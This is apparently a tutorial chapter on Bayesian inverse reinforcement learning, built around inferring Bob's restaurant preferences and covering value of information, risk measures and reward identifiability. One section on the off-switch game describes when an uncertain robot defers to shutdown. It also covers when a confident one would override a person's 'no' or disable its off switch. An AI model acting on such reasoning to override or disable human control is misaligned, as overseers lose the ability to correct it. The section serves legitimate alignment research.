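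An interval is useful in a report whose readers will use it to make different decisions. In each choice in the table, one option is clearly better even though the interval contains 0. After one visit, for example, picking Veg has an expected loss of only 0.18. The type of interval also matters. The ones in the table leave at most 5% of the probability beyond each end. In the peanut example, the shortest interval that holds 90% of the probability is the single point 1, which leaves out the illness.

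To find a restaurant's expected loss, the observer averages how far it falls short of the better restaurant across all the tables, weighting each table by its probability. Veg falls short by 20 with probability 0.1, so its expected loss is 2. Donut falls short by 1 with probability 0.9, so its expected loss is 0.9. The two losses always differ by the size of the mean utility difference, so choosing the smaller loss gives the same pick as using the mean. The expected loss of that pick also measures how much Bob still stands to lose on average.

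The most probable table gives the friend one complete description of Bob, which is easy to picture and plan for. However, which table is most probable depends on how finely the observer divides the possibilities. If the observer splits the table with a Δ of 1 into ten tables with slightly different values, each has a probability of 0.09. The table in which Bob falls ill, at 0.10, then becomes the most probable, though nothing about Bob has changed. Ramachandran and Amir warned that the most probable reward function represents the posterior less well than the mean does when the posterior has several peaks, which is typical in these problems.

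They also pointed out that the best single estimate depends on the penalty for error. The mean minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. With peanuts, the median of Δ is 1, so an observer asked for a value of Δ might reasonably say 1 and still book the donut shop.

### What knowing the truth would be worth

Before booking, the friend could call Bob and ask about the peanuts. To work out what the answer is worth, we measure everything from the donut shop, so that Donut counts as 0 and Veg as Δ. A friend who has to choose now takes the option with the higher mean and gets max(E[Δ], 0), where E stands for the average over the posterior. With peanuts that is max(−1.1, 0) = 0. A friend who first learns the true Δ picks Veg when Δ is positive and Donut otherwise, and so expects E[max(Δ, 0)], which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The value of the information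 is the difference:

E[max(Δ, 0)] − max(E[Δ], 0) = 0.9 − 0 = 0.9

At 0.1 per step, 0.9 equals nine steps of walking, so the call is worth making if it is less trouble for Bob than walking that far.

The result is the same as the expected loss from picking Donut, and this is no coincidence. The mean of Δ is the average of its positive part minus the average size of its negative part. Substituting this into the formula gives

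value of information = min(E[max(Δ, 0)], E[max(−Δ, 0)])

The first term is the expected loss from picking Donut and the second is the expected loss from picking Veg. Perfect information removes the expected loss that remains with the better pick. Its value can't be negative, because a friend who knows the truth can still make the original booking. In the 16-table example, it is worth only 0.18, or about two steps, after one visit to Veg.

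### Planning with the average table

The mean of Δ is enough to choose between two restaurants, and a similar result holds for whole plans. A plan's average total over all the utility tables equals its total under the average table, because the plan fixes how often each entry counts. For example, if Bob walks seven steps to Veg, he gets the utility of Veg once and the time cost seven times. Suppose two tables are equally probable. In one, Veg is worth 3 and each step subtracts 0.1, so the trip totals 2.3. In the other, Veg is worth 1 and each step subtracts 0.3, so the trip totals −1.1. The average of these totals is 0.6. In the average table, Veg is worth 2 and each step subtracts 0.2, which also gives 2 − 1.4 = 0.6.

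Ramachandran and Amir proved this in general. For a fixed plan, the expected return is a linear function of the rewards, so the best plan for the posterior mean reward also has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. A planner can therefore average 10,000 reward tables into one and solve a single planning problem.

The proof requires a planner who cares only about the average result, gets no further information along the way, and knows how actions lead to outcomes. To see why the last condition matters, suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that Veg is closed and Bob values it at 10, or that Veg is open and he values it at 0. Multiplying the average utility of 5 by the one-half chance that Veg is open gives 2.5, but Bob gets nothing from going in either case. Averaging also requires the tables to share a unit, because otherwise those with larger numbers dominate the mean.

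In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim objected that the best plan for the mean reward can contradict the behaviour used to infer that reward. They proposed using the most probable reward function instead, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always sends it to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between them, so the agent should always try to go right.

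Choi and Kim gave the observer the three middle rewards and a correct action for every state, and had it infer the two end rewards, each between 0 and 1. The prior for each was a bell curve centred on the true value with a variance of 1. The best plan for the posterior mean was wrong in the leftmost state with this prior, and in the two leftmost states with a uniform prior. The most probable reward function gave the correct plan under both priors.

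The prior explains part of this result. Its two bell curves, cut off at 0 and 1, have means of about 0.47 and 0.54, so on average the observer initially valued the two ends almost equally. If a move off either end leaves the agent where it is, going right from the leftmost state is best only when the right end is worth at least 3.9 times as much as the left. The prior means were far below that ratio, although the prior's peak was exactly at the true rewards.

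The rest comes from the noise in the choice model. Choi and Kim showed that a reward function makes an observed plan optimal exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Any average of such functions satisfies them too, so the mean can contradict the behaviour only if the posterior gives some probability to reward functions under which the agent made mistakes. Under the softmax rule, the posterior always gives these functions some probability, though less as α grows. A plan that departs from the agent's behaviour may be an improvement if the agent really does make mistakes, but if it made none, as in the five-state example, a low α makes the observer doubt good evidence.

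Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on larger grids, where squares in the same region share a reward. Each method saw ten walks of 50 steps by an expert. The table shows how much less the resulting plan was worth than the expert's, averaged over ten sets of walks:

| Prior | Estimate | 36 regions | 64 regions | 144 regions | 256 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prior | Mean | 2.21 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
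| True prior | Most probable | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Uniform | Mean | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Uniform | Most probable | 0.13 | 1.63 | 0.57 | 1.34 |

The most probable reward function produced the better plan in seven of the eight comparisons. But with the uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true rewards on all four grids, as we would expect, because the posterior mean minimizes expected squared error. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats Choi and Kim's objection to the mean.

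These results are consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that the mean gives the best plan on average if the posterior is right. The posterior is wrong if the choice model assumes more mistakes than the expert makes, and estimating the mean from a random walk adds sampling error. An observer who trusts the choice model and has enough draws should plan with the mean. One who has good reason to think the demonstrations are nearly perfect should raise α, which moves the mean towards agreement with them. The most probable table is a reasonable shortcut when sampling is too slow. For their two largest problems, with 576 and 1,024 regions, Choi and Kim reported results for the most probable table but not for the mean.

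### Letting the other person decide

The friend could also hand Bob both menus and let him choose. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this kind of decision for a robot that a person can switch off. The robot is considering an action that has utility U for the person, and it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. A person who knows U lets the action go ahead if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. The robot's gain from waiting is

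E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value-of-information formula with U in place of Δ. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot whose only aim is to serve the person therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent can replace uncertain rewards with their mean only if it can't learn more about them. The robot can learn more from the person's decision about the switch.

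Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A digital assistant can book a hotel for Alice, and it models her utility from the booking as uniformly distributed between −40 and 60. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves have an average utility of 30, so asking has an expected utility of 18.

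In the peanut example, Bob's friend gains 0.9 by letting him choose if Bob never makes mistakes. If Bob follows the softmax rule with α = 1, he sometimes takes donuts when he would have liked the salad more, and the gain falls to 0.66. In the 16-table example, the gain falls from 0.18 to exactly 0. The friend has already seen Bob visit Veg once, and a choice of Donut now would only cancel that evidence, leaving the friend no reason to prefer either food. So following Bob's new choice is worth no more on average than booking Veg.

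Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for noisy choices when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from waiting = σ² × (average slope of the person's approval curve) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot)

The approval curve gives the probability that the person allows the action at each value of U. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person responds strongly to how good the action is. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler's decisions are poor. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is not fully rational, the robot refrains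 from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Uncertainty beyond that made it more willing to wait but less valuable to the person, so designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible.

A confident robot needs very little noise to stop waiting. Neth's second example gives Alice a utility anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking a reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, the assistant loses some good bookings and makes some bad ones, so asking is worth

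0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

This drops below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, the assistant would do best to book even after hearing "no", because although Alice probably dislikes the hotel, she would gain much more from a booking she enjoyed than she would lose from one she didn't. Whether the assistant defers therefore depends on its prior. As Neth argues, this undermines the purpose of the model, which was to keep the robot under control without first getting its goals exactly right.

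Neth's example also distinguishes hearing an answer from having to follow it. Free information can't hurt an assistant that can still choose any action afterwards, but that guarantee doesn't hold if the assistant must follow the answer.

The original game also assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files, and only the user knows which version of the operating system is running. Only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

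| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since that code does little harm on the wrong system, and asks only about the newer code. The best arrangement therefore has the assistant act without asking half the time, even though both parties are perfectly rational and want the same thing. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

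Other assumptions also matter. Any loss from asking must be smaller than the gain, and the person's decision must be the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it can, and then decide for itself.

### Guarding against a bad outcome

Everything so far assumes a chooser who maximises expected utility. Neth notes that the value-of-information theorem assumes this too, and that people who give extra weight to bad outcomes can rationally refuse free information in case it misleads them. Many people want to give bad outcomes extra weight when they choose for someone else, so they need a summary of the bad end of the posterior.

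The simplest summary is the worst loss that any possible table allows. In the peanut example, that is 20 for Veg and 1 for Donut. However, the worst loss doesn't depend on probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of illness would rule out Veg just as a one-in-ten chance would.

Value at risk, a measure from finance, does take probability into account. At the 95% level, it is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 95% chance of staying at or below. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to plans learned from demonstrations. For each reward function drawn from the posterior, they compute how much worse the plan does than the best plan for that function. They sort these losses and find the 95th percentile, then move slightly higher to allow for the limited number of draws. With 1,000 independent draws,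 they would use the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th.

They tested the method in a driving simulator with a three-lane highway. The learner saw one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. It assumed that the reward depended only on the car's lane and on whether it was in a collision. Since multiplying every reward by ten would make every loss ten times larger, Brown and Niekum fixed the scale by making the sizes of the reward weights add up to 1. They then computed upper bounds on the loss of three driving policies, averaged over 20 runs:

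| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Value at risk, 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

Value at risk ranked the policies correctly, while the worst-case bound ranked the safest one last. The worst-case calculation puts all the weight on whichever feature differs most between the policy and the demonstration. The safe driver spent far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, so the worst case was a demonstrator who cared only about lanes. Such a demonstrator would be very unlikely to avoid every car by luck, so the posterior gives that explanation little probability.

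The method depends on α. In a separate test on grids, the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. Values of α above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds, but at α = 50 the learner treated mistakes as deliberate choices, and its bounds were often too low.

Value at risk also leaves out losses beyond its chosen level. In the peanut example, Veg has a 90% chance of no loss, so its value at risk is 0 at the 90% level and 20 at the 95% level. Donut's is 1 at both levels. A friend who used the 90% level would choose the restaurant that might make Bob ill. Conditional value at risk corrects this by averaging the losses in the worst part of the distribution. Over the worst 10%, the average is 20 for Veg and 1 for Donut.

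Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine this measure with the mean. Their planner maximises

λ × (mean return) + (1 − λ) × (average return in the worst cases)

where λ runs from 0, for a planner who looks only at the worst cases, to 1, for one who looks only at the mean. Finding the plan with the best value at risk is computationally intractable in general, but a standard linear program can solve this version. They tried it on a factory machine that passes through four stages of ageing. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while leaving them alone is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. With λ = 1 the planner never replaced anything. With λ = 0, looking at the worst 1% of cases, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values gave up a little average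 return for much better results in the worst cases.

The learner also has to decide whether to judge a plan by its total return or by its return relative to the demonstrator's. In another test, a demonstrator walked only on white squares, and the learner had to plan a route from a part of the map where a shortcut crossed red ones. When the learner used total return, even its most cautious plan took a shortcut through red, because white squares might carry a penalty too and the long way round crosses many of them. When it used return relative to the demonstrator's, its most cautious plan avoided red completely.

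The same thing happens with Bob's lunch. After one visit to Veg, Δ has a mean of 0.89 and averages −1.83 over its worst 5%. If the office always orders donuts and the friend measures any change against that, switching to Veg stops looking worthwhile once the worst cases get about a third of the weight. If the friend instead measures each restaurant against the better of the two, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 1.83 for Veg and 3 for Donut, so Veg is the better pick however cautious the friend is.

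Later work extended these methods. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) used value at risk to choose which demonstration to request next. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapted the mixture of mean and worst cases to tasks with continuous states and actions.

All of these measures depend on the tail of the posterior, which is usually the part the observer knows least about. The factory planner drew 2,000 reward functions, so its worst 1% was only 20 draws. More draws would reduce the sampling error, but they wouldn't show whether the tail probabilities are right. The 10% chance that peanuts make Bob ill came entirely from the friend's prior. If Bob visited the new Veg once, that probability would fall to less than one in a billion under the softmax model with α = 1, but until he does, every cautious summary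 depends on the friend's guess.

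## What the choices leave undetermined

One visit to the new Veg would almost have settled the question of the peanuts, but other guesses stay in the posterior no matter how many lunches the observer watches. A quantity is identified if, given the choice model, unlimited data of the kind observed would determine it. If a quantity isn't identified, many values of it fit Bob's behaviour equally well, and these values form the identified set.

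We assume here that Bob either follows the softmax rule or makes no mistakes, and that his beliefs about the streets and restaurants are correct. (False beliefs and biases, which come up in the next section, add more ambiguity.)

### Level

After Bob had chosen between Veg and Donut 100 times, the utility tables (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2) were still equally probable. Adding a constant k to every meal's utility multiplies every term in the softmax rule by exp(α × k), and this factor cancels when the terms are rescaled to sum to 1. The utility difference Δ is 1 in all three tables, so choices can determine Δ without determining either utility.

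*Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (Tolpin and Dobkin, 2021) gives an example with another Bob, whose friend Alice goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time. If α is 1, the first bar is worth log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, more to her than the second. Her choices determine only this difference, so the two bars could be worth 0.2 and 0, or 100.2 and 100.

Researchers usually deal with this by normalisation, which means picking one table to stand for all the others. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does this for sequential problems, where the agent's choices again depend only on differences between the values of its actions. For Bob, we could set Donut to 0, and Veg's entry would then be Δ. The 0 is a convention and doesn't mean that Bob is indifferent to donuts. He might dislike every meal in the neighbourhood and still choose among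 them in the same way. To learn whether he enjoys lunch at all, the observer would have to see him choose when he could also skip it.

Adding a constant is harmless only if every option contains the thing it is added to equally often. Each of Bob's walks ends in exactly one meal, so a constant on meals doesn't affect his choices, but his walks differ in length, so a constant on steps can. If we add 0.2 to each step, the time penalty of 0.1 becomes a gain of 0.1, and the seven-step trip to Veg improves by 1.4 while the four-step trip to Donut South improves by 0.8. Bob now has a stronger reason to choose Veg and a reason to take detours before he eats. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice, therefore treats constant shifts as harmless only when the number of steps is fixed or otherwise controlled.

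### Scale

The noise parameter α always multiplies Δ in the softmax rule, so choices between equally distant restaurants identify only the product α × Δ. Suppose Bob goes to Veg 73 times in 100. The product is then log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99, and each value of α implies a different Δ:

| α | Δ | What Bob is like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | Cares a lot, chooses carelessly |
| 1 | 1.0 | In between |
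| 10 | 0.1 | Hardly cares, chooses carefully |

Our earlier examples avoided this problem by setting α to 1. Many theoretical papers do the same, including *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026), which fixes the noise scale at 1 throughout. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps an explicit noise scale σ, which is 1/α in our notation. With the scale fixed at 1, a Δ of 1 is a gap equal to one unit of the chooser's noise, so it can't be compared with the Δ of someone who chooses more carefully.

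The time cost is a better unit if Bob chooses from several starting points. Suppose he goes to Veg 73% of the time when the restaurants are equally far away, and half the time when Veg is ten steps farther. The ten extra steps exactly offset his preference for Veg, so Δ equals the time cost of ten steps, whatever α is. His choices identify the ratio of Δ to the time cost per step, but not either value alone.

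Transport researchers use a ratio of this kind to put a price on travel time. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that this requires a scale normalisation, and that time and cost must be unrelated to anything the model leaves out. For example, if Bob's longer streets were also prettier, the observer would underestimate how much he minds time spent walking and overestimate how far he would walk for a salad.

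An unknown scale affects only some summaries. Since α is positive, Δ and α × Δ have the same sign, so the probability that Bob prefers salad depends only on the product. So does his next choice between equally distant restaurants. The mean of Δ, its interval and the expected loss depend on the scale, and changing the scale can even change the mean's sign.

To see how, suppose the observer considers two hypotheses equally likely. In one, α is 1 and Δ is +1. In the other, α is 0.01 and Δ is −100. Bob goes to Veg once, which has a probability of 0.731 under the first hypothesis and 0.269 under the second. These are also the posterior probabilities, because the priors are equal:

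| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Δ is above 0 | 0.731 | 0.73 |
| Mean of Δ | 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × (−100) | −26 |
| Mean of α × Δ | 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × (−1) | +0.46 |

Bob probably prefers salad, and his only observed choice was salad, but the mean of Δ strongly favours donuts. He would have to visit Veg five times in a row before the mean became positive.

Whether −26 is a sensible number depends on the time cost. If each step costs 0.1 under both hypotheses, a Δ of −100 means that Bob would walk 1,000 steps for a donut. A friend who gives that a 27% chance should book the donut shop, for the same reason as in the peanut example. But if the second hypothesis instead has a time cost of 10 per step, then under either hypothesis Bob would walk only ten extra steps for the food he prefers. The mean is then 0.731 × 10 − 0.269 × 10, or 4.6 steps in favour of Veg.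 In this case, the −26 came from averaging numbers in different units. An observer who leaves the time cost out of the table cannot tell the two cases apart.

### Bounds from a chooser who makes no mistakes

Bob's choices would reveal less about his utilities if he never made mistakes. Suppose an error-free Bob walks six extra steps to Veg, and each step lowers his utility by 0.1. The observer learns only that Δ is greater than 0.6 (ignoring exact ties). Repeating the same walk adds no information.

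The posterior mean then depends almost entirely on the prior. Suppose two observers see Bob take the same walk. The first has a uniform prior on Δ from −10 to 10, and the second has a uniform prior from −2 to 2, so both start with a mean of 0. After the walk, the first observer's posterior is uniform from 0.6 to 10, with a mean of 5.3, while the second's has a mean of 1.3. Both agree that Bob prefers salad, but the first expects that he would walk 53 extra steps for it, and the second expects 13.

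If Bob also turns Veg down when it is 15 steps farther than the donut shop, Δ must be less than 1.5. The identified set is now 0.6 to 1.5, which lies within the range of both priors, and both posterior means become 1.05. The observers agree because both priors are flat over that set. A prior that favoured small differences would give a lower mean.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They compare people who rank pairs of routes perfectly with people who rank them by a softmax rule with a known α. With unlimited data, the noisy rankings determine more about the utilities, because the frequency of errors shows how much better one route is than the other, not just which is better.

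This extra information depends on the exact form of the noise. Suppose Bob takes the better option 73% of the time whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10, perhaps because he sometimes doesn't look where he is going. His 73 visits in 100 would then show that Δ is positive but not how large it is. Skalse and colleagues point out that many kinds of noise, unlike softmax noise, would not reveal the size of the difference.

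Tolpin and Dobkin have a more basic objection to treating variation as error. In their example, Bob eats scrambled eggs on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the others. At α = 1, the softmax rule turns this into a utility difference of 0.4 in favour of eggs, which implies that eggs every morning would be best for him. Tolpin and Dobkin think he would probably be less happy without porridge. If they are right, the 0.4 reflects how often Bob wants eggs and would be a poor guide for a friend planning his breakfasts for the week.

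### Options that Bob never compared

If Noodle is closed for as long as the observer watches, Bob's choices can't reveal how much he values it. They change the observer's belief about that value only if the prior links it to how much he values the other meals.

A reliable Bob causes a similar problem even when every restaurant is open. From his usual starting point he always goes to Veg, seven steps away, so he never eats at Noodle, which is five steps away. The observer can conclude only that Noodle is worth less than Veg minus 0.2, so if Veg is worth 3, Noodle could be worth 2.7 or −1,000. A softmax Bob would eventually visit every restaurant he can reach, and how often he visited each one would reveal its value. Skalse and colleagues find the same contrast in general. With enough data from a softmax agent, values are completely undetermined only in the parts of the environment it can't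 reach, while a perfect agent's choices also allow a wide range of values for places it could reach but never visits.

Missing comparisons are harder to notice when every option has been chosen many times. Suppose Bob chooses between Veg and Donut near work, and between pizza and sushi near home. After years of watching him, the observer knows that Veg's utility exceeds Donut's by 1 and that pizza's exceeds sushi's by 0.5. Nobody has seen Bob choose between food from different neighbourhoods, so his choices don't show whether he prefers Veg or pizza.

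The posterior still gives a probability that Bob prefers Veg to pizza. If all four utilities have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, Veg now has a mean of 0.5 and pizza a mean of 0.25, each with a variance of 0.5. Their difference has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 1, so the probability is 0.60. It will still be 0.60 after another thousand meals of each kind. Under this prior, a larger margin over the alternative is evidence of a higher utility, though Veg's larger margin could just as well mean that donuts have a very low utility. If Bob ever had to choose between donuts and pizza, that choice would give evidence about how utilities in the two neighbourhoods compare.

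### Reward shaping

Methods such as PolicyWalk can give every street square its own utility, so utility can move from a meal to the street outside without changing any choice.

We can lower the utility of every step onto the last square before Veg by 5 and raise the utility of every move off it by 5, including the move into the restaurant. The meal then appears to be worth 8 instead of 3. Bob loses 5 when he reaches the square and gets it back when he leaves, so the total for each trip is the same as before. On the square, every available move gains the same 5, so the softmax probabilities don't change there either. An observer who subtracts the Donut entry from the Veg entry gets a Δ of 7 instead of 2, and no amount of watching Bob would show which number is right.

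The general rule attaches a number Φ, called a potential, to every square:

new utility of a move = old utility + Φ(next square) − Φ(current square)

Restaurants have a potential of 0, because the trip ends there. In the example, Φ is −5 on the last square before Veg and 0 everywhere else. Along any route, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potential of the starting square affects the total, and that is the same for every route from there. (If the agent discounts later rewards, Φ(next square) is multiplied by the discount.)

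Ng, Harada and Russell studied such changes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They were interested in training agents, where designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called shaping. They proved that adding a potential term or multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which behaviour is best. Any other change can make a worse plan look best unless the designer assumes more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that don't come from a potential. If we paid Bob 5 for every step onto the last square and took nothing away when he left, he could keep collecting the 5 by stepping on and off.

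For the economist or psychologist, the same theorem describes what can't be inferred from behaviour. Kang gives a short proof that adding a potential term to the reward also leaves softmax behaviour unchanged. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in economics, and Cao and colleagues (2021), in machine learning, proved the converse. If two reward functions produce the same softmax behaviour in a given environment, with the same discount and noise scale, they differ only by a potential term. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to environments with continuous states and actions, where the rewards can also differ in situations the agent has no chance of entering.

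Bob's own table doesn't have this problem. If all street squares must share one time cost, Φ has to change by the same amount with every step. Bob can walk each street in both directions, so that amount must be 0, and Φ is the same on every street square. The choices then leave undetermined only a constant added to every meal, which doesn't affect Δ. This result depends on the assumption of a shared time cost. If Bob enjoys the tree-lined street that leads to Veg, the model will attribute that enjoyment to the salad.

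Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the utility of one action in every state. Kang's example of such an anchor is from John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, where the anchor is replacing the engine. For Bob, it could be giving up and taking a taxi home, which we set to 0 from every square. With α = 1, the observer can then work out the rest as follows:

1. On some square, Bob walks north 7.4 times as often as he takes the taxi. The logarithm of 7.4 is 2, so walking north is worth 2 more than the taxi. Since the taxi is worth 0, walking north is worth 2.
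2. The same calculation on the next square gives the value of every move there. Suppose Bob can expect 2.1 from that square onwards.
3. The step north must therefore have a utility of 2 − 2.1 = −0.1, which is the time cost.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because utilities that satisfy it can reproduce any softmax behaviour. For the same reason, Bob's behaviour can never show that the anchor is wrong. If the taxi is actually cheaper from some squares than from others, the difference appears in the calculated utilities of the streets instead.

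Machine-learning researchers have also tried to learn which part of an apparent reward is potential, using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. According to Kang's analysis, this method succeeds only if rewards depend on the state alone, the result of every move is certain, the environment is sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

### How the prior fills the gaps

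Bayes' rule gives a posterior in all of these cases, whether or not the choices identify anything. Let θ stand for the part of the problem that the choices identify, such as α × Δ, and let η stand for everything else. The likelihood depends only on θ, so when we multiply it by the prior and rescale, the result splits into two factors:

P(θ, η | choices) = P(θ | choices) × P(η | θ)

The observer learns about θ in the usual way. The second factor comes directly from the prior and stays the same no matter how many choices the observer sees. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes this limitation as "no Bayesian free lunch." The observer can always analyse such a model with a proper prior (one whose probabilities sum to 1), but the data will not change the distribution of some quantities. In our earlier example with normal priors, the sum of the utilities of Veg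 and Donut was such a quantity.

Poirier also warns about improper priors, which spread probability evenly over an unlimited range. If the observer uses such priors for both Veg and Donut, the posterior for their common level stays spread over the whole number line. It has no finite total, so the observer can't rescale it to total one, and a sampler would drift along the line without settling.

Comparing the marginals before and after the data is a useful check, but it can fail to show that a utility isn't identified. In the same normal example, the choices don't identify Veg's utility, but its standard deviation still fell from 1 to 0.71 because the prior links that utility to Δ, which the choices do identify. Once Δ is known, more choices don't reduce the standard deviation any further.

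The noise parameter provides a more extreme case. Suppose α could be 0.1, 1 or 10, with equal probability, and Bob goes to Veg 73% of the time forever. The observer learns that α × Δ is 0.99. Two observers who have different priors for Δ end up in very different places:

| Prior for Δ | Probability that α = 0.1 (Δ = 9.9) | Probability that α = 1 (Δ = 1.0) | Probability that α = 10 (Δ = 0.1) | Mean of Δ |
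|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 9.1 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0% | 86% | 14% | 0.87 |

For the observer with the uniform prior, the probability that α is 0.1 rises from 33% to 90% because of the prior for Δ. If α is 0.1, that prior spreads α × Δ between −1 and 1, and a value of 0.99 is unremarkable. If α is 10, it spreads the product between −100 and 100, and a value so close to 0 would be unlikely. The observer with the normal prior rules out α = 0.1 because Δ would then have to be 9.9, almost ten standard deviations from the mean. Both observers have seen unlimited data, but their estimates of Δ differ by a factor of ten.

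Credible sets, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence sets, have a related problem when the data determine only a range of possible values, called the identified set. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Moon and Schorfheide (2012) show that in large samples, the credible set containing the most probable values leaves out parts of the estimated identified set. Frequentist confidence sets, which aim to cover the truth in a stated share of repeated samples, extend beyond its edges.

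For example, suppose a Bob who makes no mistakes walks six extra steps to Veg, and the observer has a normal prior for Δ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable 90% of the posterior runs from 0.6 to about 1.9. The walk only shows that Δ is above 0.6 and is equally consistent with a Δ of 5 or 50, so the interval probably looks like a more precise measurement than it is. The upper end comes entirely from the prior, and repeating the walk would never move it.

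Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the identified set and information about the conditional prior, P(η | θ) in our notation, along with the credible set. For Bob, the report would include the lower bound of 0.6 on Δ implied by his walk, the fact that the prior puts more weight on small differences, and the resulting credible set of 0.6 to 1.9. The friend could then decide whether to trust the upper limit of 1.9.

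Another option is to study the identified set itself. *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* (2016) discusses questions such as whether the data rule out a particular feature having a positive effect on utility. The corresponding question for Bob is whether any table that fits his choices has him preferring donuts. After the six-step walk, none does, whatever the shape of the observer's prior. The drawback is that many questions then have no single answer. For example, the observer can conclude only that Bob would walk more than six steps for a salad, not exactly how far.

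*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) also starts from the feasible set, which contains all the reward functions that fit the observed behavior. It defines one such set for agents that behave perfectly and one for each of two kinds of softmax agent. It then represents the set by its centroid, or average point. An average is convenient for planning, but it depends on the limits and weights the researcher chooses. For a reliable Bob, the average was 5.3 with one limit and 1.3 with another.

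### Which ambiguities change the decision

An ambiguity is harmless if every table that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. They work out which changes to the rewards would leave each kind of data the same, and which changes would leave each decision the same. If every change that the data can't detect is also one that doesn't affect the decision, the data are good enough. The table below gives some of their results, for unlimited data from a single environment and a known α wherever there is noise:

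| What the observer sees | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Softmax choices at every step | Potential terms; how utility is divided among the chance results of a move; moves that the agent can never reach |
| Softmax comparisons between complete routes | Potential terms that are equal at every starting point; moves that the agent can never reach |
| Softmax comparisons between parts of routes | Only moves that are impossible |
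| Perfect choices between gambles over complete routes | Potential terms that are equal at every starting point; scale; moves that the agent can never reach |
| The complete plan of a perfect agent | Any change that keeps the same moves best in every state |

Comparisons between parts of routes are so informative because they can be very short. The observer could ask Bob to compare one step down the tree-lined street with no step, which would show whether he likes the street or only the salad at the end. In practice, people rarely get to make such comparisons.

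Most of these ambiguities are harmless for an observer who only wants the best plan in the same environment. A potential term can change Δ from 2 to 7 without changing Bob's best route, so a robot that fetches his lunch would do equally well with either table. The scale doesn't affect the robot's route either.

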